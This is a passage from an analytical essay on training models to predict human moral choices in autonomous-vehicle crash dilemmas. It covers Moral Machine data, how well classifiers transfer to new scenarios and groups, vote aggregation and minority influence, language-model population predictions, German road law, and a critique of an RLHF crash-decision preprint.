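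In the intersection scenario, all three components affected the ratings, and together with the participants' ethical leanings they explained about 49% of the variation. In the pet scenario, the same analysis explained about 8%, roughly what pure noise would be expected to explain with that many terms and participants. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that the pet vignettes did not convey the three components effectively, and dropped that scenario from their later analyses. They may be right, but a designer who applied the intersection results to a new situation would not know in advance whether they would carry over.

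NC State's press release, *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?*, presents the findings more confidently. In it, Dubljević says that philosophers of every school reached the same conclusions, which means "we can generalize the findings". At most, this agreement supports generalising from one school of philosophers to another. The press release does not mention that the model worked in only one of the two scenarios.

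The vignettes also told participants how each journey ended, which a vehicle cannot know when it has to act. A classifier given the outcome as an input would therefore have the same kind of leak as one given response times. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that judgements for vehicles should be based on the risk beforehand, and that people may blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one who took the same risk. Their participants also rated human drivers rather than choosing what an autonomous vehicle should do.

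### What simplified cases are good for

Even critics of trolley cases accept that they have a use. Cecchini and colleagues concede that binary choices suit experiments because researchers can vary one factor while holding the others fixed. Kallioinen and colleagues add that the dilemmas were meant to reveal which values conflict, not to prescribe how a car should crash. They cite an argument by Bonnefon and colleagues that such conflicts will appear in accident statistics even if no car ever faces a trolley problem. For example, autonomous vehicles might reduce deaths while making pedestrians a larger share of the victims, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable.

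This is a good defence of experiments that test whether a factor matters. If people are randomly assigned to one of two videos that differ only in one pedestrian, and the two groups choose differently, the pedestrian caused the difference. No study of real crashes could show this as clearly.

Defending crash dilemmas as experiments rather than blueprints does little to justify using the trained classifier's weights elsewhere, because an experiment measures a factor's effect with everything else held at values the researchers chose. In the intersection scenario, stopping at the yellow light raised the rating by 1.8 points if the parent was abusive and by 3.2 if the parent was caring. An experiment with only abusive parents would have isolated the effect of stopping perfectly, but its estimate would have been little more than half the effect for caring parents. In the tunnel scenario, the effect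 of the driver's risk also depended on the risk to the pedestrians.

### A protocol for testing transfer

A better test would use more scenarios, which need not require more responses. The Waterloo researchers could have shown each of their 204 participants 12 videos drawn at random from the 35 combinations of zero to five pedestrians in each lane, leaving out the empty road. At a single time to collision, that gives the same 2,448 rows and about 70 answers per combination. The share of participants making each choice would have a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points, but a model would have 35 situations to learn from. Sütfeld and colleagues similarly accepted fewer answers per scenario when they spread their trials over 153 pairs of obstacles.

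At every step below, the researchers should publish the classifier's predictions before they look at the answers, as Agrawal and colleagues did in their follow-up experiments. They should also test the classifier on people absent from the training data, and use it only if its Brier score is better than that of a simple rule such as "harm fewer people".

1. Leave one configuration out. The researchers train on 34 configurations, predict the share who change lane in the remaining one, and repeat this for all 35. It is an easy test, because (4-3) has close neighbours such as (4-2) and (5-3) in the training data.
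2. Interpolate. They leave out all 11 configurations with three pedestrians in either lane, so that the model has to infer the effect of three from those of two and four. They can do the same with time, by collecting answers at one and three seconds and predicting those at two.
3. Extrapolate. They train on lanes with up to three pedestrians and test on four and five. Different algorithms will now disagree for reasons unrelated to the data. A logistic regression that predicts 82% in (0-3) might predict 92% in (0-5), whereas boosted trees stay at 82% because they have no split above three. The researchers can then change things that were constant in training, such as the direction of the swerve or the speed of the car.
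4. Add uncertainty. They replace certain collisions with risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, including cases with equal risks in both lanes, where the obvious adaptation of the value-of-life model failed. They can also make the scene itself uncertain, for example with a shape in the left lane that has an even chance of being a person.
5. Change the medium. They present the same configurations as text, as video and in a driving simulator, and test the model on each without retraining it. A random half of any participants who both answer questions and drive should drive first, so that the order does not bias the comparison.

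Some people will answer differently in a new medium just because they are inconsistent. If 12% change their answer when they see the same video twice, and 15% change it between video and text, the medium has made little difference. Researchers can't repeat a surprise crash in a simulator this way, because it surprises each driver only once. They have to compare the share of drivers making each choice in separate groups, which takes more people. They would need about 60 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Pradhan and colleagues found, between 69% and 44%.

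## Testing whether learned choices carry over to other people

Splitting the data by person tests a classifier on new people, but only on people from the same source as the training data. The Waterloo participants were North Americans who take part in paid online studies, and none was between 31 and 64. No split of their choices can show how well a model predicts the choices of a 45-year-old or of someone in Japan.

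A model with age in years as a feature can make a prediction for the 45-year-old, but the prediction depends on the algorithm. Suppose 90% of the younger participants and 50% of the older ones change lanes. A logistic regression fits a smooth curve across the gap between the groups and predicts about 75% for someone halfway between them. A decision stump splits somewhere in the gap, usually in the middle, so it would predict 90% for a 47-year-old and 50% for a 48-year-old. Because no participants fall in the gap, we can't tell from the data which model is more accurate there.

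The Moral Machine's visitors came from almost everywhere, but they chose to take part. Awad and colleagues had data from 2.3 million of them, including demographic information for about 586,000. Only 27% of this smaller group were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues suggest the sample may resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. Even if it does, these cars also put pedestrians at risk, who may not be early adopters.

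### How a good average can hide a bad group

Suppose 1,000 people face the same crash dilemma, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. In group A 90% change lanes, and in group B 30% do. A model without a feature for the group gives everyone the overall share, an 84% probability of changing lanes, and so predicts "changed lane" for all of them:

| | People | Changed lane | Model's accuracy | Brier score |
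|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0.094 |
| Group B | 100 | 30% | 30% | 0.502 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84% | 84% | 0.134 |

The model is wrong about most of group B, even though its overall accuracy looks respectable. Its Brier score for them is twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone a probability of one half. If a manufacturer used the model where the groups were equal in size, the model's accuracy would fall to 60%, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

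Adding the group as a feature would fix this, provided the training data include enough people from group B. If the researchers had recruited only from group A, they would have reported 90% accuracy and seen no sign of a problem.

### How much countries differ

Awad and colleagues measured each country's preferences with conjoint analysis, which separates the effects of several factors that vary at once. For each of nine factors, they calculated how much more often people spared characters with one attribute than characters with the opposite one, averaging over everything else in the pictures. The 49-point preference for the young means people spared the young group in roughly 74.5% of dilemmas between young and old, and the old group in 25.5%.

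They identified each visitor's country from the internet address and kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Each country then had nine numbers, which they standardised so that all nine preferences varied equally between countries. Finally, they grouped similar countries step by step, and found three large clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
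- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some countries with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also has a much weaker preference for humans over pets, and strong preferences for women and for fit people. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for people who cross legally are about equally strong in every cluster.

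Standardising makes these differences hard to judge, because a large gap on the standardised scale may be only a few percentage points. It also matters whether the majority choice changes. If a country's preference for the young were half the global average, people there would still spare the young in about 62% of dilemmas. A classifier trained elsewhere would predict the majority choice correctly, but a model that predicts shares would be off by 12 points. Most of the differences seem to be in the strength of a preference, not its direction. In nearly all countries, for example, people preferred to spare women, but by different amounts.

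The estimates for small countries are also rough. If 101 people complete one session each, they answer about 202 dilemmas that contrast young and old, so a 49-point preference has a margin of error of about 12 points. The clustering gives such a country the same weight as the one with 448,125 respondents.

Still, noise alone would not produce the patterns that Awad and colleagues found. Countries that differ more from the United States culturally also differ more from it in their preferences, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. But some of these differences could come from who visits the website. If visitors are mostly wealthy students in a poor country but more mixed in a rich one, comparing the two countries partly means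 comparing students with everyone else.

Personal characteristics had little effect on people's choices in the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues analysed responses from 492,921 people who had answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these six characteristics had an effect as large as 0.1 on any of the nine preferences, and none divided people into groups that preferred opposite outcomes. The Waterloo researchers hope to predict choices from age and gender. These results suggest that may be difficult, although the Moral Machine's visitors had no time limit and did not have to react to a moving scene.

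### Reweighting and repeating the experiment

Researchers can partly correct an unrepresentative sample by post-stratification, which gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups. If women make up 27% of a sample and 50% of the population, each woman's answer gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.27, or 1.85, and each man's gets 0.50 / 0.73, or 0.68. If 80% of women and 60% of men choose the same option, the raw share choosing it is 65% and the weighted share is 70%.

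Awad and colleagues reweighted the Americans in their survey to match census data on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the nine preferences stayed the same, except for the small preference concerning passengers and pedestrians. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics did not much distort the American results. Reweighting could not correct for respondents' interest in driverless cars or moral puzzles, because the census does not measure either. It also could not make the Waterloo sample representative, because that sample included nobody aged 31 to 64.

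Another check is to repeat the experiment with people who did not seek it out. Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann did this with 34 participants in a laboratory in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, testing the two largest and two smallest of the original Moral Machine effects. Participants significantly preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and pedestrians over passengers. They also leaned towards letting the car stay on course, but not significantly (p = 0.36). An experiment with 34 people could easily miss a small effect, and the sample is no more representative than the original one. Still, the results suggest that the large preferences are not limited to people who look for moral dilemmas online.

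After each choice, participants saw a decision supposedly made by an artificial intelligence and rated how acceptable it was. Bertheau and colleagues found that participants rated decisions far higher when they matched their own. A vehicle that follows the majority's choices may therefore be unacceptable to the minority.

### Letting individuals borrow from their group

A model can allow for disagreement by giving each person their own weights, but a person who answers 13 dilemmas provides very little information about 18 weights. The hierarchical Bayesian model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* fills the gap with information about other people. It has three levels:

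1. A dilemma's characters become counts of 18 abstract features, such as "old", "female" or "doctor". A female doctor counts towards both of the last two.
2. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the usual logistic formula turns the difference between the two outcomes' totals into a probability of swerving.
3. Each person's weights come from a bell curve around the group's average weights. The model also estimates how widely people vary on each feature and which weights tend to go together.

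Because the weights are linked, one answer can change several estimates. If people who care strongly about infants also tend to care strongly about pregnant women, a person's choice to save an infant raises the model's estimate of how much they value pregnant women, even if none of their dilemmas included one.

A simplified calculation with one weight shows the borrowing. Suppose the group's average weight is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. One person's own answers suggest a weight of 2, with a standard error of 1 because there are so few of them. The best estimate is an average of the two numbers, in which the person's own answers count for

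0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

so the estimate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8. If further answers reduce the standard error to 0.25, the person's own answers count for 0.8 and the estimate rises to 1.7.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 people, drawn from 10,000 Moral Machine visitors. They trained it on each person's first eight choices and predicted the other five. Separate models for each person did not improve as the sample grew, because each used only that person's answers. The hierarchical model did improve, and it outperformed both the separate models and models that gave everyone the same weights. The 1,727 Americans in another sample took longer over dilemmas in which the model's predicted probability was close to one half, so its predictions also reasonably indicated which choices were difficult.

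This is good evidence that eight answers are enough to be useful when a model can combine them with other people's. But the five test choices came from the same people as the training choices, so the experiment did not test the model on new people. For someone who has answered no questions, the model can use only the group's average and spread, and both may be wrong if that person belongs to a group absent from the data.

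Borrowing makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for unusual people, especially those who differ most from their group. The person in the example may really have a weight of 2, but the model starts with 0.8 because most people are near 0.5. Researchers can reduce this problem by fitting separate averages for different countries or age groups, if they have enough people in each. Kim and colleagues treated everyone in a sample as one group in their prediction test.

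### One model per voter

Noothigattu and colleagues also begin with individual models, but they want a single decision for the vehicle. On the Moral Machine data their method works like this:

1. Each of 1.3 million voters compares about 14 pairs of outcomes.
2. A program fits 23 weights to each voter's answers. They cover the 20 types of character, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
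3. It averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In a dilemma, the vehicle multiplies the features of each available outcome by the average weights and chooses the outcome with the highest total.

Because the models are averaged in advance, the vehicle does not have to consult 1.3 million of them in a fraction of a second. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, if the averaged model describes the population, the outcome with the highest total would be acceptable under most common voting rules, so the method does not depend on which of these rules is chosen.

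Each voter's 14 answers cannot determine the 23 weights in that voter's model. Usually many different sets of weights would fit all the answers perfectly, and the fitting method that Noothigattu and colleagues describe has no penalty to stop the weights from growing. In a simulation with only ten weights per voter, decisions based on the fitted models matched those based on the true preferences 84.3% of the time when each voter had answered 30 comparisons, and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few, and point to Kim and colleagues' remedy of assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. They also expect much of the noise from hasty or poorly informed answers to cancel out in the average across voters.

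Averaging voters' weights gives more influence to voters with large weights. Suppose three voters have weights of 4, −1 and −1 for some feature. The average is 0.67, so the result follows the one voter with a positive weight over the two with negative weights. This might be defensible if the 4 reflected a stronger conviction, but it may only reflect greater consistency across 14 choices.

Noothigattu and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.2% on the Moral Machine data when there are two possible outcomes, falling to 95.1% with ten. Accuracy here means how often the averaged model made the same decision as a vote among the individual models, across 3,000 test dilemmas. The figures show that averaging loses little compared with holding that vote. They do not measure how well the system predicts people's choices, because both methods can agree and be wrong if the individual models misrepresent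 their voters.

### When averaging leaves a minority with too little

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how often a minority gets its way under such a system. They imagine a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same preferences. They scale each group's weights to the same overall size so that neither group gains influence by having stronger preferences.

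Suppose a majority of 70% cares only about saving more people, and a minority of 30% cares only about saving those who cross legally. As pairs of weights, for number and legality, these preferences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

With weights of 0.7 on number and 0.3 on legality, a larger group of pedestrians with an advantage of 0.4 on number scores 0.28, and a smaller group with an advantage of 0.6 on legality scores 0.18. The larger group therefore wins. The smaller group wins only if its advantage on legality is more than 0.7 / 0.3 (about 2.3) times the larger group's advantage on number.

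To find how often that happens, Feffer and colleagues treat the weights as arrows and measure the angles between them:

minority's share of disputes = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

Here the average points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's arrow, and the minority's arrow is 90 degrees away. The minority therefore wins 23.2 / 90, or 26%, of the disputes, slightly less than its 30% share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart:

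| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes won by the 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

A minority therefore has the least influence when its preferences differ most from the majority's. The exact percentages assume that dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, which will not be true of real crashes. Comparing them with 30% also assumes that a minority deserves a proportional share of decisions. If people voted separately on each dilemma, this minority would lose every time, so averaging gives it more influence than majority rule would.

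The result is worse if people misreport their preferences to influence the average. Suppose the majority claims to have the weights (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted to hit people who cross legally. The average becomes (0.63, 0), which is exactly the direction the majority wanted, and the minority wins nothing. In this example, the minority cannot do better by lying too. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither would gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Some pairs of groups have no stable outcome.

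Visitors to a website in 2016 had little reason to plan like this. People might if they knew their answers would guide real cars, so the objection is stronger against a working system than against the existing data. But the shortfall in the table occurs even when everyone answers honestly.

#### Choosing a person at random

Feffer and colleagues discuss a remedy called randomised dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30% minority then has a 30% chance of deciding, and nobody gains by lying, because each person's answers either decide the outcome or have no effect.

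The system has considerable drawbacks. It uses only the choices of the person it picks, and economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance, particularly for momentous decisions. If it draws a new name for each crash, two identical crashes on the same day can end differently, and nobody could give the victims' families a reason for the difference. If it draws one name for a whole fleet, the minority has a 30% chance of getting its way in every dispute and a 70% chance of getting its way in none.

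Taking the median of each weight instead of the average also removes any one person's incentive to lie, but in the two-group example the majority then wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues do not claim to have found a satisfactory formula. They recommend that people with conflicting values also have a chance to discuss them, which a website that collects clicks does not provide.

### Asking a language model what a population would choose

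Large language models, which learn from text, offer a cheaper way to predict the choices of people who haven't been surveyed. A researcher describes a population and a dilemma, and asks the model what percentage would choose each option. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 such models on 20 data sets, including the Moral Machine.

The score measures how much closer a prediction is to people's answers than an even split. Suppose 80% of people choose to swerve and the model predicts 70%. In a simplified two-option version of the score, the model is off by 10 points and an even split is off by 30, so the score is 100 × (1 − 10/30), or about 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split scores 0.

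The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. In the example, that score would mean predicting that 62% of people swerve when 80% do. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both scored about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten did worse than always predicting an even split. Hu and colleagues report that the models predicted answers to opinion surveys better than choices in the Moral Machine or between gambles.

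All of these models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Larger models scored higher, and scores correlated closely with results on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. But giving models more time to reason before answering made almost no difference, so progress on mathematics or programming may not carry over to this task.

Developers usually give a model further training to make it follow instructions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. It improved predictions where people largely agreed but worsened them where people were most divided. With two options, the effect reversed at a split of roughly 76% to 24%. The assistants that most people use may therefore be worst at predicting choices in divisive dilemmas, which are the ones researchers would most like to predict.

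Models were also worse at predicting specific groups than general populations. Hu and colleagues tested this on five large opinion surveys, not on the Moral Machine, and picked questions on which groups differed strongly. Naming a group lowered the scores of five leading models by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The average drop was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 1.5 for age, and 9.9 for how religious people were.

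An even split is also a weak baseline. A better one for testing a language model on a new country is a logistic regression trained on other countries' choices, which would already reflect the widespread preferences for sparing humans and larger groups. The Moral Machine's results are public and widely discussed, so a fair test also needs new dilemmas whose answers haven't been published.

### Holding out whole groups

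To test whether a model's predictions carry over to other people, researchers should leave an entire group out of the training data, predict its choices, and repeat this for every group. Leaving out a single country is a fairly easy test, because a model trained without Uruguay can still learn from Argentina and Chile. Leaving out the whole Southern cluster is harder, and is closer to the situation of a manufacturer entering a market where it has no data. Researchers can also hold out scenarios, so that both the people and the crashes are new to the model.

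They should report the score for the worst group next to the mean, together with two comparisons, as in these invented accuracies:

| Group left out | Trained on the other groups | Trained on other people in this group | Constant classifier for this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

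Groups C and D have similarly poor scores in the first column, but for different reasons. People in group C are predictable but follow a different pattern from everyone else, so collecting data from them would help. In group D, even a model trained on the group's own choices barely beats the constant classifier, so more data of the same kind would not help, though better features might.

The worst group's score can exaggerate a model's weakness, because with many groups one of them will score badly by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.75 in each of 130 countries, and researchers test it on 100 independent choices from each. The lowest of the 130 scores will typically be about 0.64. To avoid this, researchers can use half of the test data to find the worst group and the other half to score it. They should also choose the groups before looking at the results, and include combinations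 such as older women if there is enough data.

The Waterloo researchers could run a small version of this test with their existing data by training on the 102 younger drivers and predicting the choices of the 102 older ones, then doing the reverse. They would have to recruit drivers aged 31 to 64 to test the ages in between. With a hundred of them, the researchers could estimate an accuracy of around 0.8 in each scenario to within about eight percentage points.

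## From predicting choices to steering a vehicle

Suppose a classifier passes every test so far, and predicts the choices of new people in new scenarios better than any simple rule. A manufacturer who wants a car to act on its predictions still needs an argument with four premises:

1. What people choose in a crash dilemma is the right standard for what the car should do.
2. The experiment measures what people choose.
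3. The model predicts those choices in real crashes.
4. The car can give the model its inputs in time to act.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. *Classification of Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Driving* offers evidence mainly for the third, and that evidence comes from its own 12 scenarios.

### Whether people's choices are the right standard

Sütfeld and colleagues state the first premise explicitly. They argue that models of ethics for self-driving cars should aim to match what humans decide in the same context, because moral judgement depends heavily on context and a comprehensive model of it is out of reach. In a commentary on their article, Keeling (2017) objected that this lets snap judgements determine what is right in a collision, even though people cannot think critically under such pressure. He proposed starting instead from one of the best moral theories,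 such as utilitarianism or contractualism, which looks for principles that people could justify to one another.

In their *Response*, Sütfeld and colleagues point out that participants with four seconds to choose were highly consistent, and that those with one second made broadly the same choices. They see no sign that critical thinking had broken down. But people who share a prejudice are also consistent, and many of the choices in this experiment were easy, such as those between a person and an animal.

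Their criticism of moral theories is more persuasive. Philosophers have not agreed on which theory is right, and the theories don't provide the numbers a car needs. Utilitarianism might even require a car to hit a cyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet reduces the expected harm.

Sütfeld and colleagues also deny that they want cars to copy people unreflectively. The weights in a logistic regression are readable, so designers can change or remove them to fit the law or a moral theory. In saying this, Sütfeld and colleagues concede much of Keeling's point. If the law or a theory overrides the weights whenever they conflict, people's choices are no longer the standard of what is right and only supply starting values for questions that the law and the theory leave open. This smaller role is easier to defend, but somebody has to decide which questions are open.

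LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to the way researchers score such models. Researchers compare machine-learning systems on benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a score. The labels in a benchmark of animal photographs record which animal is in each picture, but those in the Moral Machine data record what visitors preferred. A high score therefore shows that a system agrees with the visitors, not that its decisions are ethical.

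LaCroix adds that philosophers compare dilemmas, such as diverting a trolley and pushing a man off a bridge, to find out why people judge them differently. Their conclusions always take the conditional form "if these are your intuitions, this principle explains them". Using a dilemma to validate an algorithm is therefore a category mistake, because dilemmas are designed to have no right answer.

Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that public acceptance is the closest thing to a benchmark anyone will have. LaCroix accepts this, but objects that researchers often measure acceptance and present the result as ethics. The abstract of the Waterloo classification article does this when it concludes from AUC values that the model can prioritise human safety.

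The criticism fits some of its other targets less well. LaCroix cites Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model as an example, but they wanted to infer people's values, so people's choices were the right thing to test it against. LaCroix also concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could validate an algorithm if philosophers had established that utilitarianism, for instance, was correct. The obstacle is therefore the lack of agreed answers rather than the design of the dilemmas.

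Noothigattu and colleagues could avoid the objection by defending their voting system as a fair procedure. Citizens vote on taxes without claiming that the majority must be correct. But a fair vote needs an electorate that represents the people affected and knows what it is deciding. The Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers, and nobody asked them to set rules for vehicles. Averaging their weights can also leave a minority with very little influence.

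### What German law excludes

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed, strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The commission could only recommend rules, but Germany's Road Traffic Act now contains a binding one. Section 1e of the act, which the legal website Verkehrslexikon reproduces, requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

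- Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it must endanger one human life or another, it does not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

Here is how the two texts bear on features that researchers have used:

| Learned feature | Road Traffic Act | Ethics Commission |
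|---|---|---|
| Victims' age, sex or fitness | Excluded | Excluded |
| Victims' occupation, status or criminal record | Probably excluded as personal characteristics | Not listed by name |
| Human or animal | Humans first | Humans first |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pedestrian or passenger | Not mentioned | People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who don't |
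| Number of people in each lane | Not mentioned | Allowed in part |

The Waterloo researchers' features describe the person making the choice, and the act's wording does not clearly cover such features. A car that used them would not rank pedestrians by age, but its owner's age could affect whether a pedestrian survived.

Removing the excluded features can reduce accuracy a little or a lot. Sütfeld's cluster model, with one weight for all single humans, did almost as well as the model with a weight for each obstacle. On the Moral Machine data, giving all humans the same weight lowered the accuracy of Agrawal and colleagues' model by about ten percentage points. A lawful model would therefore predict the visitors' choices much less accurately than an unlawful one, so accuracy is a poor way to choose a model for a real car.

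Deleting the weight for age may not stop the model from favouring children. If it also has the pedestrians' height or walking speed, it can learn the same preference from those. Designers would have to test for this, for example by comparing a child with a kneeling adult of the same height, as Faulhaber and colleagues did.

#### Counting victims

The commission prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be hit, so a rule that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Once the victims are identifiable, it does not allow a car to sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases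 where several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only limit the number of deaths.

The condition that everyone's risk falls equally is hard to meet. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five. If cars always stay in their lane, and that lane is equally likely to contain the one or the five, each person has a one-in-two chance of being hit. If cars always spare the larger group, the chance falls to one in six for someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people, but someone who always walks alone is hit every time.

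The act leaves the question open, and *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a legal analysis, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. In the (1-5) scenario, where the pedestrians have no personal characteristics, the act gives human life the highest priority but does not settle which lane the car should take.

International rules and guidelines do not answer the question either. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), an analysis by researchers at a Hungarian university, finds that the European Union's AI Act increasingly requires transparency, human oversight and accountability, but prescribes no substantive moral rules. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes United Nations guidelines from 2023 that compare an automated vehicle with a model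 of a "competent and careful" driver, for instance when another car cuts in. The comparison uses measures such as the time to collision and the gap to the vehicle ahead. In such situations, everyone benefits from the same behaviour.

### From the experiment to the road

The second premise fails whenever a label does not record a choice, as when a Waterloo participant was too slow to press the key. Better experiments can fix this. Some evidence also suggests that people's choices don't depend much on how the dilemma is presented. *How does the method change what we measure?* reports two studies that compared traffic dilemmas in virtual reality with written ones. Participants found it easier to put themselves in the virtual situation (5.1 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale), but their choices were largely the same.

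This suggests that both methods measure the same thing, but it may not be what a manufacturer needs to know. The Ethics Commission imagines a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead, where the driver can go over the cliff or risk killing the children. A driver who chooses the cliff accepts their own death, but if a programmer makes that choice in advance, someone else has imposed death on the passenger. So a perfect record of what drivers do would not show what people would authorise a manufacturer to do to them. Researchers can ask about that directly, as de Melo and colleagues did by having participants program their own car.

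Choices changed with the layout of the road, the time available and the risk of injury, which is evidence against the third premise. A test on real roads would be more convincing than another experiment, but crash dilemmas are rare, and nobody records what the public would have chosen in them. German law could help a little. According to the text on Verkehrslexikon, the keeper of an autonomous vehicle must store data when the vehicle has an accident or near-accident, or makes an unplanned swerve or lane change. The licensing authority may give universities the non-personal data for accident research.

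Researchers could reconstruct these events, show them to people, and see whether a model trained on invented dilemmas predicts their answers. They would also learn how many real emergencies leave a car with a choice of victims. The act's list of data includes the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration but not the positions of pedestrians, so researchers would also need camera recordings.

### Whether the car has time to choose

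A car needs the classifier only if it is too late to stop but not too late to change lanes. A rough calculation shows how often that happens. Suppose the car needs half a second to react, can brake or accelerate sideways at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, and must move 3.5 metres to reach the next lane. With speed v and acceleration a, the time it needs before impact is

to stop: 0.5 + v / 2a

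to change lanes: 0.5 + √(2 × 3.5 / a)

| Conditions | Time needed to stop | Time needed to change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry road | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 100 km/h, dry road | 2.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 50 km/h, snow (a = 2) | 4.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The Waterloo videos present participants with a dilemma only because the experiment does not let them brake. At the speed shown, a car that has time to change lanes also has time to stop. With two seconds, it would stop about seven metres before the crossing. With one second, it could not reach the left lane, but braking would reduce its speed at impact to about 35 km/h.

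The calculation is crude, since a car may not have to cross a whole lane to miss someone. Dilemmas remain possible at higher speeds, on slippery roads or when the brakes fail. The car then has a second or two to work out who is in each lane. The commission wrote in 2017 that the technology did not yet have the information to assess an accident's consequences reliably. LaCroix recalls a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car's software apparently kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle between "vehicle", "person" and "other object".

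Both examples are old, and better sensors could make the fourth premise more plausible. But a car that recognises pedestrians sooner also has more time to brake, so it is less likely to need the classifier.

### A program that chooses the manoeuvre

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, go beyond predicting choices and train a program to act. When braking cannot prevent a collision, the program is meant to override the car's ordinary software and choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that developers also use to train chatbots:

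1. People compare two responses to a collision scenario and pick the more ethical one.
2. A reward model learns to give the preferred responses higher scores. The difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one response to the other, by the same logistic formula as in a value-of-life model.
3. A second network, the policy, tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The reward model's score counts for 70% of the reward, and a fixed set of safety rules for 30%.

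The dataset contains 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each is a list of 40 numbers describing features such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. Every scenario also has a "utilitarian" answer, based on a rulebook, which is the action that harms the fewest pedestrians. That action is swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

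The policy trained with human feedback gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers replaced human feedback with a reward they had specified, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, and that the model learned this preference faithfully.

The results do not support that conclusion very well. A classifier that always swerved left would be right in half of the 200 scenarios, so an accuracy of 42.5% suggests that something went wrong in training. The policy never swerved left, but it did swerve right, and it is not obvious why a taste for self-sacrifice or a reluctance to intervene would make it favour one direction over the other. According to the preprint, the training curves also confirm that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the human preferences, which is hard to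 reconcile with having learned those preferences faithfully.

The preferences came from two people. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may hold only for those two, though their abstract says the method learns ethics "as humans live it".

The 90.3% accuracy isn't impressive either, because the inputs include the number of pedestrians in each direction. A one-line program that picked the direction with the fewest pedestrians should match nearly every utilitarian answer. The figure is also the highest point on a training curve, and it doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200.

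In a second version, the researchers defined the "Kantian" answer as staying on course in every scenario. The policy learned to do this, but the researchers rightly treat the result only as a check that the software works. Neither version has driven a car, even in simulation, because each scenario is a single decision based on a row of numbers.

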